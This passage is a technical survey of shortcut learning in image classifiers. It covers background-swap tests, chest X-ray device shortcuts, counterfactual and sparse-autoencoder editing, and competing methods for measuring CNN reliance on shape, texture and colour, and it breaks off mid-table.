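Removing a background always means putting something else in its place. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) therefore cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images each. One test set had backgrounds from random classes. As a control, another had backgrounds from other images of the same class, which gave similar pasting artefacts but kept the background matched to the object.

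The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on its images of the nine classes.

| Training images | Original photographs | Background from the same class | Background from a random class | Difference due to background class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

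Random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of both networks by about 20 percentage points. For the network trained on all of ImageNet, most of this drop also occurred in the control, where the new background matched the object. Without the control, the two networks would seem equally reliant on the background.

Xiao and colleagues also report that a network trained on a smaller set of images needed the background to classify 35% of the test images correctly. They counted images that the network got right originally but wrong with a random background. That network's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 53.6% with random backgrounds, but it also fell to 73.8% in the same control, with matching backgrounds. The network therefore probably got some of the 35% wrong because of the pasting.

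They also searched for the most misleading backgrounds, and found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This worst-case figure depends on how many backgrounds the search includes. If each background misled the network for only 1 in 500 objects, independently of the others, a search through 1,000 backgrounds would still find a misleading one for about 86% of objects.

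Training on objects with random backgrounds almost eliminated the dependence on the background. The resulting network was 71.3% accurate with matching backgrounds and 71.5% with random ones. But its accuracy on the original photographs was only 73.2%, compared with 86.0% for the network trained on those photographs.

These results are from 2020, and Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested whether the dependence persists in 35 networks, including newer CNNs and vision transformers. They pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 260 backgrounds to make 953,862 images. For each background, they ranked the classes by how much each differed from the class of the object originally photographed there, based on the weights that ten trained networks use to compute class scores.

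Accuracy fell steadily as objects became less similar to the original one. The average drop was 14.5 percentage points between the 25 most similar classes and the 25 least similar. Part of this drop arose because some cut-out objects are harder to recognise on any background. Adjusting for the particular cut-out, the background, and the object's size and position reduced the average drop to 9.9 points, and every network still showed a decline.

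The result depends on how one measures similarity. Distances based on CLIP's text embeddings or on WordNet (a hierarchy of word meanings) produced different curves. Accuracy therefore tracks how similarly classifiers represent the two classes, which isn't the same as how odd the combination would seem to a person. Most backgrounds, especially natural scenes, lowered accuracy as the mismatch grew, but some, more often scenes with people or buildings, raised it.

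CLIP was the only vision-language model among the 35, and its accuracy also fell, so learning from captions did not remove its dependence on backgrounds. But CLIP dates from 2021 and only matches images with text, so this is weak evidence about current models that answer questions about images.

Bersch and colleagues also looked inside a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, to see how the background causes errors. In this network, one extra list of numbers, the class token, collects information from the patches and determines the answer. In some errors, many patches indicated the correct object, but the class token did not. The correct class was among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes replaced the top answer with the runner-up corrected 4,277 of them but made 456 correct answers wrong. This suggests that the network had detected the object but failed to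 use the information, although the researchers tuned the rule on the same images. In most of the additional errors at larger distances, however, few patches indicated the object.

### Chest drains and other medical artefacts

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a CNN had an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. The AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it.

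One would expect this gap if the network relied on drains, but the two groups contain different patients. Doctors may be more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see. Probing the embeddings of a model such as MedCLIP, a vision-language model for medical images, doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only whether the model encodes drains. A direct test would be to remove the drain from an X-ray and leave the pneumothorax in place.

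*PRISM* (2025) describes using a diffusion model to remove medical devices from chest X-rays in response to a text instruction. A classifier trained to detect such devices still classified the edited images as containing them. The suggested reason is that devices often occurred together with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, so the classifier had learned to associate the two. The edit may also have left faint traces of the device.

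Retraining the classifier with edited images corrected the error in the examples shown. But the classifier could have learned to recognise marks left by the editing model, which would also indicate that the device was gone. Pairs of real X-rays taken before and after a doctor removed a device would help rule this out, although the patient's condition may also have changed in between.

Edits are particularly useful when the test data contain the same bias as the training data. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports tests on classifiers for pleural effusion, trained on data in which the disease was correlated with the view (the direction in which the X-rays passed through the patient). Accuracy on equally biased test data couldn't show that the classifiers relied on the view, but generating a version of each image with the other view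 did. Under the strongest bias, the change rate, which measures how often switching the view altered the prediction, was 0.593.

Adding view-switched images to the training data reduced the rate to 0.115. Duplicating images with rare combinations of view and disease was less effective, and so were standard changes such as cropping and rotation. The results depend on the generator changing the view without altering the signs of disease. According to the paper, the method's assumptions probably don't hold exactly for real data.

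Besides drains and views, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) lists many other possible shortcuts, including tubes, ECG electrodes, surgical clips, pacemakers, image borders, text printed on the image and signs that the patient was lying down. Each needs its own control edit. For a pacemaker, the control might be an equal-sized edit to the other side of the chest. No single patch of the image shows that the patient was lying down, so a generative model has to change the whole X-ray.

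### Changing one attribute with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to produce images by removing noise in small steps. To edit a photograph, one can add enough noise to obscure its details but not its layout, then have the model remove the noise. A text instruction or a classifier's gradient steers each step towards the desired change. More noise allows larger changes, but less of the original image survives. Some methods therefore restore the original pixels outside the area meant to change.

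The main danger is that the editing model also changes other features. A diffusion model learns which features occur together, so if most images with chest drains also show a pneumothorax, it may erase both when instructed to remove the drain. That would lower the classifier's output even if the classifier relied only on the disease. Xiao and colleagues avoided using neural networks to fill in backgrounds because they feared that one might fill a gap in a picture of a flower with an insect, since the two often appear together.

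Several checks can reveal unintended changes:

- Subtract the original image from the edited one to see where the pixels differ.
- Run separate classifiers for other attributes on both versions.
- Ask experts who don't know the purpose of the edit what has changed.
- Pass the image through the same model without requesting a change.

The last check is a control edit. Suppose removing a drain lowers the predicted probability of pneumothorax from 0.90 to 0.50, and passing the image through the editing model without requesting a change lowers it to 0.80. Then the processing accounts for 0.10 of the 0.40 drop, and the requested edit accounts for the other 0.30. But if the editing model also erased the pneumothorax when it removed the drain, part of the 0.30 is due to that, and this control can't show how much.

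Expert checks are therefore important in medicine. *RoentMod* (2025), which describes another model for editing chest X-rays, notes that an earlier method made accurate edits but also hallucinated changes, and that no radiologists helped evaluate it. It also mentions methods that build into the generator assumptions about which features cause others, so that changing one feature doesn't also change those that usually accompany it.

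### Searching for an edit that changes the answer

The edits described so far begin with a feature that a person has named. A counterfactual explainer instead searches for a change to the image that alters the classifier's answer, and a person then looks at what has changed. In the usual formulation, it looks for the image x̃ that minimises

d(x, x̃), subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M,

where x is the original image, d is a measure of distance, f is a score that is positive for the original answer, and M is the set of realistic images. A diffusion model typically keeps the result close to M.

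Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that a realistic image and a small change are not enough. They set out three requirements:

- Fidelity: the change must reflect how the classifier behaves more generally, and not exploit a local quirk in its output.
- Understandability: only a few meaningful features should change.
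- Sufficiency: if several features can change the answer, the explainer should produce different counterfactuals that reveal them.

To test for local quirks, they train a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and check whether the edited image changes its answer too. To measure understandability, they compare attribute scores before and after the edit and compute

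1 − (average change in the other attributes) / (largest change in any attribute).

Suppose an edit changes the score for "smiling" by 0.8 and the scores for the other attributes by 0.08 on average. The result is 1 − 0.08/0.8 = 0.90. If the other scores change by 0.6 on average, the result is 0.25. The attribute scores come from another neural network, which may have shortcuts of its own. For example, if its score for "young" partly depends on smiling, editing the smile will change that score even when the apparent age stays the same.

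The smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) looks for counterfactuals, which are edited versions of an image that change the classifier's answer. It edits the image by following the gradients of a smoother network trained to imitate the classifier, and after each step it restores pixels that don't need to change. Once it has found one counterfactual, it blocks the same change and looks for another. On images of squares, the search changed the classifier's answer in 100% of cases with the smoother network and 2% without it.

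Another test used a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of faces in which an added copyright-style tag was correlated with smiling. The table compares SCE with three earlier methods. The third column is the product of the first two. The last column is the share of the classifier's errors that disappeared when it was retrained using the counterfactuals, with a simulated user who knew the correct answers.

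| Method | Answer changed | Of those, also changed in the imitation | Both changed | Errors removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 9% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 94% | 69.6% |

DiME usually changed the classifier's answer, but few of its edits had the same effect on the imitation, so a high success rate alone is weak evidence that a person can learn anything from the edits. The comparison may favour SCE, because SCE searches with one imitation of the classifier and the test uses another. SCE also led in the retraining results, which don't have this problem. Its advantage was smaller for a vision transformer trained on the same faces, where retraining removed 30.9% of errors.

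An edit that changes the original network's answer but not the imitation's still shows something about the original network. However, it doesn't point to a feature that a person could recognise or that would matter in other images.

Searching for several counterfactuals can reveal different shortcuts. For a blond-hair classifier, SCE found one edit that darkened the hair and another that changed features associated with being male or female. The second edit suggests that the classifier relies on gender. To confirm this, an analyst would have to make the same change to new faces without altering the hair, and include a control edit. The search selects edits that change the classifier's answer, so its success rate doesn't measure how much the classifier relies on gender in general.

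### Testing features that cannot be edited separately

Some features are impossible to change without changing others. Dermatologists use the symmetry of a skin lesion in diagnosis, but making a lesion more symmetrical also changes its area, border and average colour, and there are many ways to make it more symmetrical. *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2020) proposes a statistical test for such cases. The test needs only the feature's value X, the network's output P and the true label Y for each image.

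The test follows from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two quantities are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or both have a common cause. The output can't cause a feature of the image. In the causal model that Reimers and colleagues use, the only possible common cause is the label, because both the feature and the output tend to differ between classes. So if the feature and the output are still dependent among images with the same label, the feature must affect the output.

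In the earlier example of wolves and dogs, a network that uses only head shape has an output that correlates with snow across all 200 photographs. Among the wolves alone, it gives the same answer with and without snow, so the correlation disappears.

Reimers and colleagues demonstrated the test on noisy images of a box or a cross. Seven small patterns occurred in every box and in no cross, so any one of them was enough to tell the classes apart. The researchers trained a network that could detect only one of these patterns. The presence of each of the seven accounted for at least 97.8% of the variation in the network's output. Once the researchers took the label into account, only the pattern the network had learned remained significantly related to the output.

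They then applied the test to a classifier for everyday photographs. An object's horizontal position affected the output for 10 of 80 classes, and its vertical position for 51. This makes sense because training included mirrored images but not upside-down ones. For skin lesions, symmetry was related to the score for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth (p = 0.022), but not to the score for melanoma (p = 0.632). With two tests at a threshold of 0.05, there is about a 10% chance of at least one false positive, so the keratosis result is weak evidence.

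Negative results also need careful interpretation. The test found no evidence that the area an object covered mattered for seven of the 80 classes, including toasters and hairdryers. Reimers and colleagues suggest that the network may recognise these two from their surroundings. But each of the two appeared in fewer than 75 images, compared with an average of 1,267 per class, so the test may have had too little data to detect an effect.

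The test's main weakness is its assumption about common causes. Suppose wolves in snowy photographs also have thicker winter coats, and the network relies on the coat. Its output will then vary with the snow even among wolves, and the test will wrongly identify snow as relevant. This problem hardly arose in the box-and-cross example because only random noise varied within a class, but real photographs vary in many related ways. An analyst can also control for the coat, but only after thinking of it and measuring it. The test also shows only whether a feature is relevant, not how large its effect is, so editing the image is preferable whenever possible.

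### Editing features inside the network

One can also test a feature by changing the network's embedding of the image instead of the image itself. It is hard to know what to change, because one feature is usually spread over many numbers, and each number responds to several features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. It is trained to reconstruct the embedding accurately while using few nonzero entries. Each entry then often responds to something a person can recognise, such as blue feathers.

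Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained an SAE that turns the 768 numbers for an image patch into 24,576. To edit a feature, they change its entry, reconstruct the embedding and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct in the first place. For a single feature, this amounts to

h′ = h + (a′ − a) × v,

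where h is the embedding, a and a′ are the old and new values of the entry, and v is the direction the SAE has learned for it. For example, if h = (3, 1), a = 2 and v = (0.6, 0.8), setting the entry to zero gives h′ = (1.8, −0.6). The later layers of the network then process h′ as usual.

A CLIP-based classifier identified a bird in a photograph as a blue jay. The most active entry on the bird's wing also responded to blue feathers in other images, and reducing that entry changed the classifier's answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In another network, which labels each part of a scene, suppressing a "sand" entry changed the label of a beach to earth and water but left the rest of the scene largely unaffected. Stevens and colleagues found these examples by exploring features manually. The examples show that such edits can have the expected effect, but not how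 often they do.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a more controlled design to study a CNN that identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. For each of eight features, such as landing gear or fuselage windows, he selected the 50 image patches where it was most active. He blurred each patch and, for comparison, a random patch of the same image. He also suppressed the feature and, for comparison, a random feature. Because he did not add back the reconstruction error, as Stevens and colleagues had, he also passed the embeddings through the SAE without suppressing anything. Sharma concluded that the information behind a prediction is often distributed across several regions and features. Suppressing one feature can therefore have little effect even if the network relies on the aircraft part that feature represents, just as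 hiding a horse's head may have little effect when its body is visible.

These edits can also correct a network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts, including one where a vision transformer relied on graffiti. Suppressing the internal features that correspond to these shortcuts reduced the model's reliance on them and barely affected overall accuracy.

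Suppressing an SAE feature shows that the output depends on a particular direction in the embedding, but not what that direction represents. People usually name a feature after the patches where it is most active, but attention mixes information from the whole image, so the patches that cause the activation may be elsewhere. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature that appeared to respond to an open mouth but did so only when eyes and a nose were also present. They used attribution methods to identify the patches that drive a feature, then confirmed the result by inserting those patches and measuring how strongly the feature activated.

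Editing images can catch mistakes in automated audits. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* includes instructions for an AI system to decide whether each SAE feature in a chest X-ray model is a shortcut. The system sees X-rays with the feature's most active patches highlighted and must judge only what is highlighted. If a feature is most active on the lung but responds to a drain elsewhere, the system could wrongly classify it as legitimate. Removing the drain would expose the mistake, because the feature's activity would fall even though the highlighted patch had not changed.

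## Measuring reliance on shape, texture and colour

An analyst can paint over a watermark, but shape, texture and colour run through the whole image, and editing one usually changes the others. This has made it hard to settle whether CNNs recognise objects mainly by shape or by texture. Four studies published between 2018 and 2026 give conflicting answers, partly because they measured different things.

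### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the common view that CNNs assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They first turned photographs of 160 objects into greyscale images, black silhouettes and line drawings of the edges. Four CNNs recognised the greyscale images almost perfectly, but did much worse than people on the silhouettes and worse still on the drawings. This could mean that the networks needed texture, or only that they had never seen a line drawing before.

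To avoid this ambiguity, Geirhos and colleagues made images that look more like photographs but combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. This design is known as cue conflict. They used style transfer, which adjusts an image until a CNN's responses to it match the content of one picture and the surface statistics of another. The source images were the 160 objects and 48 textures, from the same 16 everyday categories, and all four CNNs had classified every one correctly. The researchers made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, and 1,200 of the resulting images combined two different categories.

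Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. If n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet (an early CNN), 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. When Geirhos and colleagues told another group of people to ignore the shapes and name the textures, that group still showed a substantial shape bias.

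The networks' preference for texture seems to come largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. They also tested BagNet-9, a CNN that can only use areas of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five answers included the correct class for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones after it was trained on them. Small patches of surface are therefore enough to classify most of ImageNet, and ordinary training does little to make a network learn larger features.

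### Preferring a feature without needing it

Shape bias measures preference, and a network can prefer a feature without depending on it. Suppose a network gives a class 1.0 points if the texture matches and 0.8 points if the shape matches. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 1.0 and "cat" gets 0.8. The network always picks the class that matches the texture in such images, so its shape bias is 0%.

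On an ordinary photograph of a cat, the network gives "cat" 1.8 points. If an edit removes all the texture, "cat" still gets 0.8 and every other class gets 0, so the network still answers "cat". It gives the same answer if the shape is removed instead. Although this network has the strongest possible preference for texture, removing texture doesn't reduce its accuracy. The score for "cat" falls by 1.0 without texture and by 0.8 without shape, so the network relies on the two features to nearly the same degree.

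### Faults in the conflict images

Cue conflict has several problems even as a measure of preference. Burgert and colleagues point out that the texture of an image can also carry colour and pieces of shape. For example, the source image for a "bottle" texture shows many bottles side by side, so a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised the outline of a small bottle.

The two features also differ in strength. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers more of the image than the shape does. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The networks still tended towards texture, but less strongly.

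People, by contrast, identify the shape in conflict images more easily than the texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. Part of the human preference for shape may therefore reflect textures that people couldn't identify. Burgert and colleagues note that the icons in the original experiment may have added to this preference, because each showed the outline of an object. None of these studies repeated that experiment with written labels, so the size of the icons' effect is unknown.

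Shape bias does not measure how well a network recognises either shape or texture. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A network's shape bias can also rise just because the network has become worse at recognising texture.

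Their last objection is that cue conflict considers only the classes that belong to its 16 categories, while a network trained on ImageNet chooses among a thousand. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", dropping "rabbit" turns a wrong answer into a right one. In tests by Kim and colleagues, restricting the labels changed the ratio only slightly. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22% with the restricted labels and just under 20% with all of them.

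### Showing one feature at a time

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which shows each feature alone. Its 6,000 images come from 20 classes, ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses and iPods, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. To isolate a shape, they separate the object from its background, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours in white on black. To isolate a texture, they cut patches from inside the object and rearrange them.

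People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. Their agreement with each other was also higher than on the conflict images, rising from 0.73 to 0.98 for shape and from 0.29 to 0.80 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The score for each feature depends on how highly the network ranks the correct class among all its classes. If r_i is the rank of the correct class for image i, and there are N images, then

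sensitivity = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1/r_i.

For three images with ranks of 1, 2 and 4, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. Accuracy would be 0.33, since only a rank of 1 counts as correct. Shape preference is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities.

The table compares these sensitivities with the shape bias that Kim and colleagues measured for the same networks on the original conflict images, using the restricted labels.

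| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias in cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 26% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, repainted and ordinary images, then ordinary images only | 0.68 | 0.54 | 23% |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

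BagNet-9 is a useful check because a network that processes only tiny areas of an image should barely recognise shapes. The ordinary ResNet-50 is almost equally sensitive to shape and texture, although it classifies by texture in most cases where the two conflict. The modern training recipe, which includes blending and distorting images, makes the network better at recognising both but hardly changes its shape bias.

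The measures disagree most for the network in the last row, which underwent adversarial training, meaning it was exposed to tiny pixel changes designed to mislead it. It follows shape in 74% of conflicts, but it is worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 at recognising either feature alone. Its high shape bias therefore does not reflect a better grasp of shape, at least for line drawings.

Kim and colleagues tested whether REFINED-BIAS gave the results they expected for 32 versions of ResNet-50. It showed a higher shape preference after four kinds of training that should favour shape, and no significant effect from adversarial training. Cue conflict gave the expected result for only one of the five groups, the networks trained on images with distorted textures. For networks trained on blended or partly masked images, it showed a significant shift towards texture. But Kim and colleagues assumed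 that adversarial training should favour neither feature, and a non-significant result for 12 networks is weak evidence of no effect.

The choice of classes also affects the results. When Kim and colleagues used classes without a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four shape-favouring groups showed a significant increase. The shape and texture images also come from different classes, so a difference between the two sensitivities may partly reflect how easy hourglasses are to recognise compared with strawberries. In addition, the shape images are line drawings, which Geirhos and colleagues had stopped using because networks may fail on them just because they are unfamiliar. In REFINED-BIAS, ordinary CNNs correctly classify 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures on average.

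### Suppressing one feature at a time

To find out what a network needs in ordinary photographs, one has to start with ordinary photographs and weaken one feature. Burgert and colleagues did this with 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and four edits:

- Global shape: cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffle the patches.
- Local shape: do the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose patches are about 37 pixels wide and break up parts such as heads and wheels.
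- Texture: apply a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- Colour: convert the image to greyscale.

Twenty people classified the same photographs, each shown for 0.2 seconds. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a shuffled image by remembering the original. Participants chose from written category names instead of icons. The table shows relative accuracy, which is the share of the original accuracy that remained after each edit.

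| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (ViT) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape harmed every network's performance by far the most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture, and that the conflict images may have revealed a reliance on local shape instead. The modern training recipe raised ResNet-50 from 28% to 62% without changing its design, so the weakness isn't built into the architecture.

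The pattern also held for most individual classes. Across all thousand ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50's relative accuracy averaged 24% with local shape disrupted and 62% with texture smoothed, and 88% of the classes lost more from the disruption of local shape. The exceptions include zebras, corn, stone walls and spider's webs, which keep much of their appearance when their pieces are shuffled.

The comparison with people is less reliable because the networks had to pass the 0.5 threshold described earlier, while people only had to pick a category. If the network's answer is instead the category with the highest total probability, ConvNeXtV2 keeps 75% of its accuracy with local shape disrupted, almost the same as people. The basic ResNet-50 rises only to 36%, still far below people.

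Shuffling also adds a grid of sharp lines between the patches, unrelated to the object. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied only these lines onto the unshuffled photograph. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone caused about half of the basic ResNet-50's loss from shuffling and about two thirds of the loss for the version with modern training, but only a small part of ConvNeXtV2's. The lines interrupt some contours, so part of their effect may come from lost shape information. Even so, the losses from shuffling overstate how much the two ResNets rely on the arrangement of the parts. The lines mattered less with a 4 by 4 grid. Burgert and colleagues did not report this control for the 6 by 6 grid they used in the main experiment.

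### Colour in medical images, texture in aerial photographs

Suppression doesn't require images with two competing answers, so it also works for X-rays or satellite pictures, where nobody could sensibly combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five medical and five remote-sensing datasets. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they subtracted the accuracy of random guessing:

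relative accuracy = (accuracy after the edit − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

With five classes, chance accuracy is 20%, so a fall in accuracy from 60% to 40% gives a value of 0.5, whereas the simple ratio would be 0.67.

Networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape. The medical networks depended more on colour, which carries diagnostic information in stained tissue, blood cells and skin. One medical dataset consisted of chest X-rays, which are already grey, so removing colour had no effect. The remote-sensing networks lost the most performance when the filter smoothed texture, probably because fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline.

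These are averages over a few varied datasets. Texture mattered for tissue samples and blood cells, but little for skin lesions or retinas. The retina network was only 57.5% accurate on unedited images, so its accuracy could drop only a little before reaching chance. Which features a network relies on depends on its training as well as its domain. Remote-sensing networks that started from ImageNet weights lost up to 20% less from edits to texture or colour than those trained from scratch, and in some cases up to 7% more from edits to shape.

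### How strong is each edit?

All these comparisons assume that the edits are equally strong. Suppose a network loses half a percentage point of accuracy for every percent of the information about the class that an edit destroys, whichever feature carried it. If shuffling destroys 80% of the information and a filter destroys 30%, shuffling lowers accuracy by 40 points and the filter lowers it by 15. The network would seem to rely much more on shape, although it relies on both features equally.

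Burgert and colleagues checked what their edits remove. They measured texture by the variation within small windows and the amount of fine detail in the image. They measured shape by comparing the edges and brightness gradients at each position with those of the original. On both scales, 1 means nothing has changed. The bilateral filter left texture at 0.52 and shape at 0.80, while shuffling on a 6 by 6 grid left texture at 1.00 and shape at 0.18.

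Each edit therefore mainly affects the intended feature, but the filter leaves half of the texture, while the shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Even if both edits left the same fraction, they might not be equally strong, because the two scales measure different things. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows this by moving an image five pixels sideways. The object is as easy to recognise as before, but its shape score drops sharply because the edges no longer line up with those of the original.

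They propose a common scale, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder an edit makes it to tell the categories apart. It works as follows:

1. Describe each of 800 unedited photographs, chosen in the same way as those of Burgert and colleagues, by a long list of numbers. The numbers record patterns of coarse and fine detail in different parts of the image and don't come from a neural network.
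2. Reduce each list to at most 512 numbers, then find up to 15 directions that best separate the 16 categories.
3. Apply an edit to all the photographs and place the edited versions in the same space.
4. Compute the separation J of the categories before and after the edit.

The separation is

J = Σₖ nₖ ‖μₖ − μ‖² / Σₖ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖²,

where zᵢ is the position of image i, μₖ is the centre of category k, nₖ is the number of images in that category and μ is the overall centre. The inner sum in the denominator covers the images of category k. The top of the fraction measures how far apart the categories are, and the bottom measures how widely each one spreads. The index is then

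SDI = 1 − J_edited / J_clean.

Suppose one category has images at −1 and 1 on a line, and another has images at 3 and 5. The category centres, 0 and 4, are each 2 away from the overall centre, and each image is 1 away from its category's centre, so J = (4 × 2²) / (4 × 1²) = 4. If an edit moves the centres to 1 and 3 but leaves the spread within each category unchanged, J falls to 1 and the SDI is 0.75.

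Jiang and colleagues applied Gaussian blur to suppress texture and grid distortion to suppress shape, both at many strengths. Grid distortion stretches the image smoothly but unevenly. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found.

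### What reversed the result

Jiang and colleagues attribute the reversal to comparing edits at equal strength. But they also replaced both edits, using blur instead of the bilateral filter and distortion instead of shuffling. Their results before matching help separate the effect of matching strength from the effect of changing the edits. The table shows the relative accuracy at one fixed setting of each edit.

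| Network | Blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |
| Average | 68.3% | 72.3% |

Four of the five CNNs already lost more under blur, and so did the average. At these settings, matching by SDI changes the direction of the result only for EfficientNet, so most of the reversal seems to come from the new edits.

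In Burgert and colleagues' earlier data, too, a milder edit to shape is enough to make texture seem more important, even with their original methods. They based their conclusion on shuffling patches in a 6 by 6 grid. With a 3 by 3 grid, seven of their eight CNNs lost more from smoothing the texture than from shuffling the patches. The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% with the texture smoothed and 83% with the patches shuffled.

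The new edits also have weaknesses. Blur affects shape as well as texture because it softens the object's contours. Jiang and colleagues found that blur reduced the match between the brightness gradients to 0.57, whereas the bilateral filter had left it at 0.86 in the earlier study. Some of the accuracy lost under blur may therefore be due to damaged shape. Grid distortion reduced the same measure to 0.015, but that figure has the same problem that the five-pixel shift exposed. A bent cat may have almost no edges in their original positions and still have a recognisable head, ears and tail.

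The SDI also has a statistical problem, because Jiang and colleagues calculated J_clean on the same 800 unedited photographs they had used to choose the directions that best separate the categories. With 512 numbers per image, some directions will separate the categories by accident. If those numbers were pure noise, unrelated to the categories, the fitted directions would still give an expected J of about 1.9 on the images used for fitting, compared with about 0.02 on new images made of the same kind of noise.

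Real photographs do contain information about their categories, so the error is probably smaller. But any edit that moves the images can destroy the accidental part of the separation without making the objects harder to recognise. If blur and distortion destroy it at different rates, two edits with the same SDI can still differ in strength. Jiang and colleagues found similar trends with other measures of separation, but those measures have the same problem if they use the same fitted space. Finding the directions on one set of photographs and calculating the SDI on another would largely solve the problem.

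Human accuracy is another rough way to match the strength of the edits. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, people lost 3.5% of their accuracy when images were shuffled in a 3 by 3 grid and 2.1% when texture was smoothed, so the two edits were about equally mild for people. The basic ResNet-50 lost 16.8% and 20.5%, respectively. By this measure, it relies slightly more on texture relative to shape than people do. But people were nearly perfect under both edits, so small differences in their accuracy can't show precisely how strong the edits were.

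The evidence shows that CNNs are much more fragile than people when an edit breaks objects into small pieces, and that modern training reduces this weakness. It doesn't yet support a general ranking of shape and texture for CNNs. The five vision transformers tested by Jiang and colleagues were more robust than the CNNs on average, but they show no clear ranking either, because they kept 84% of their accuracy under both blur and distortion. A firmer answer would require running all four edits on the same networks at several strengths.

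### What each design measures

All four studies use ResNet-50, so their designs can be compared directly, although the researchers didn't all use the same trained copy.

| Design | What it measures | Result for an ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting shape and texture | Which feature decides the answer | Texture in 78% of the answers that match either |
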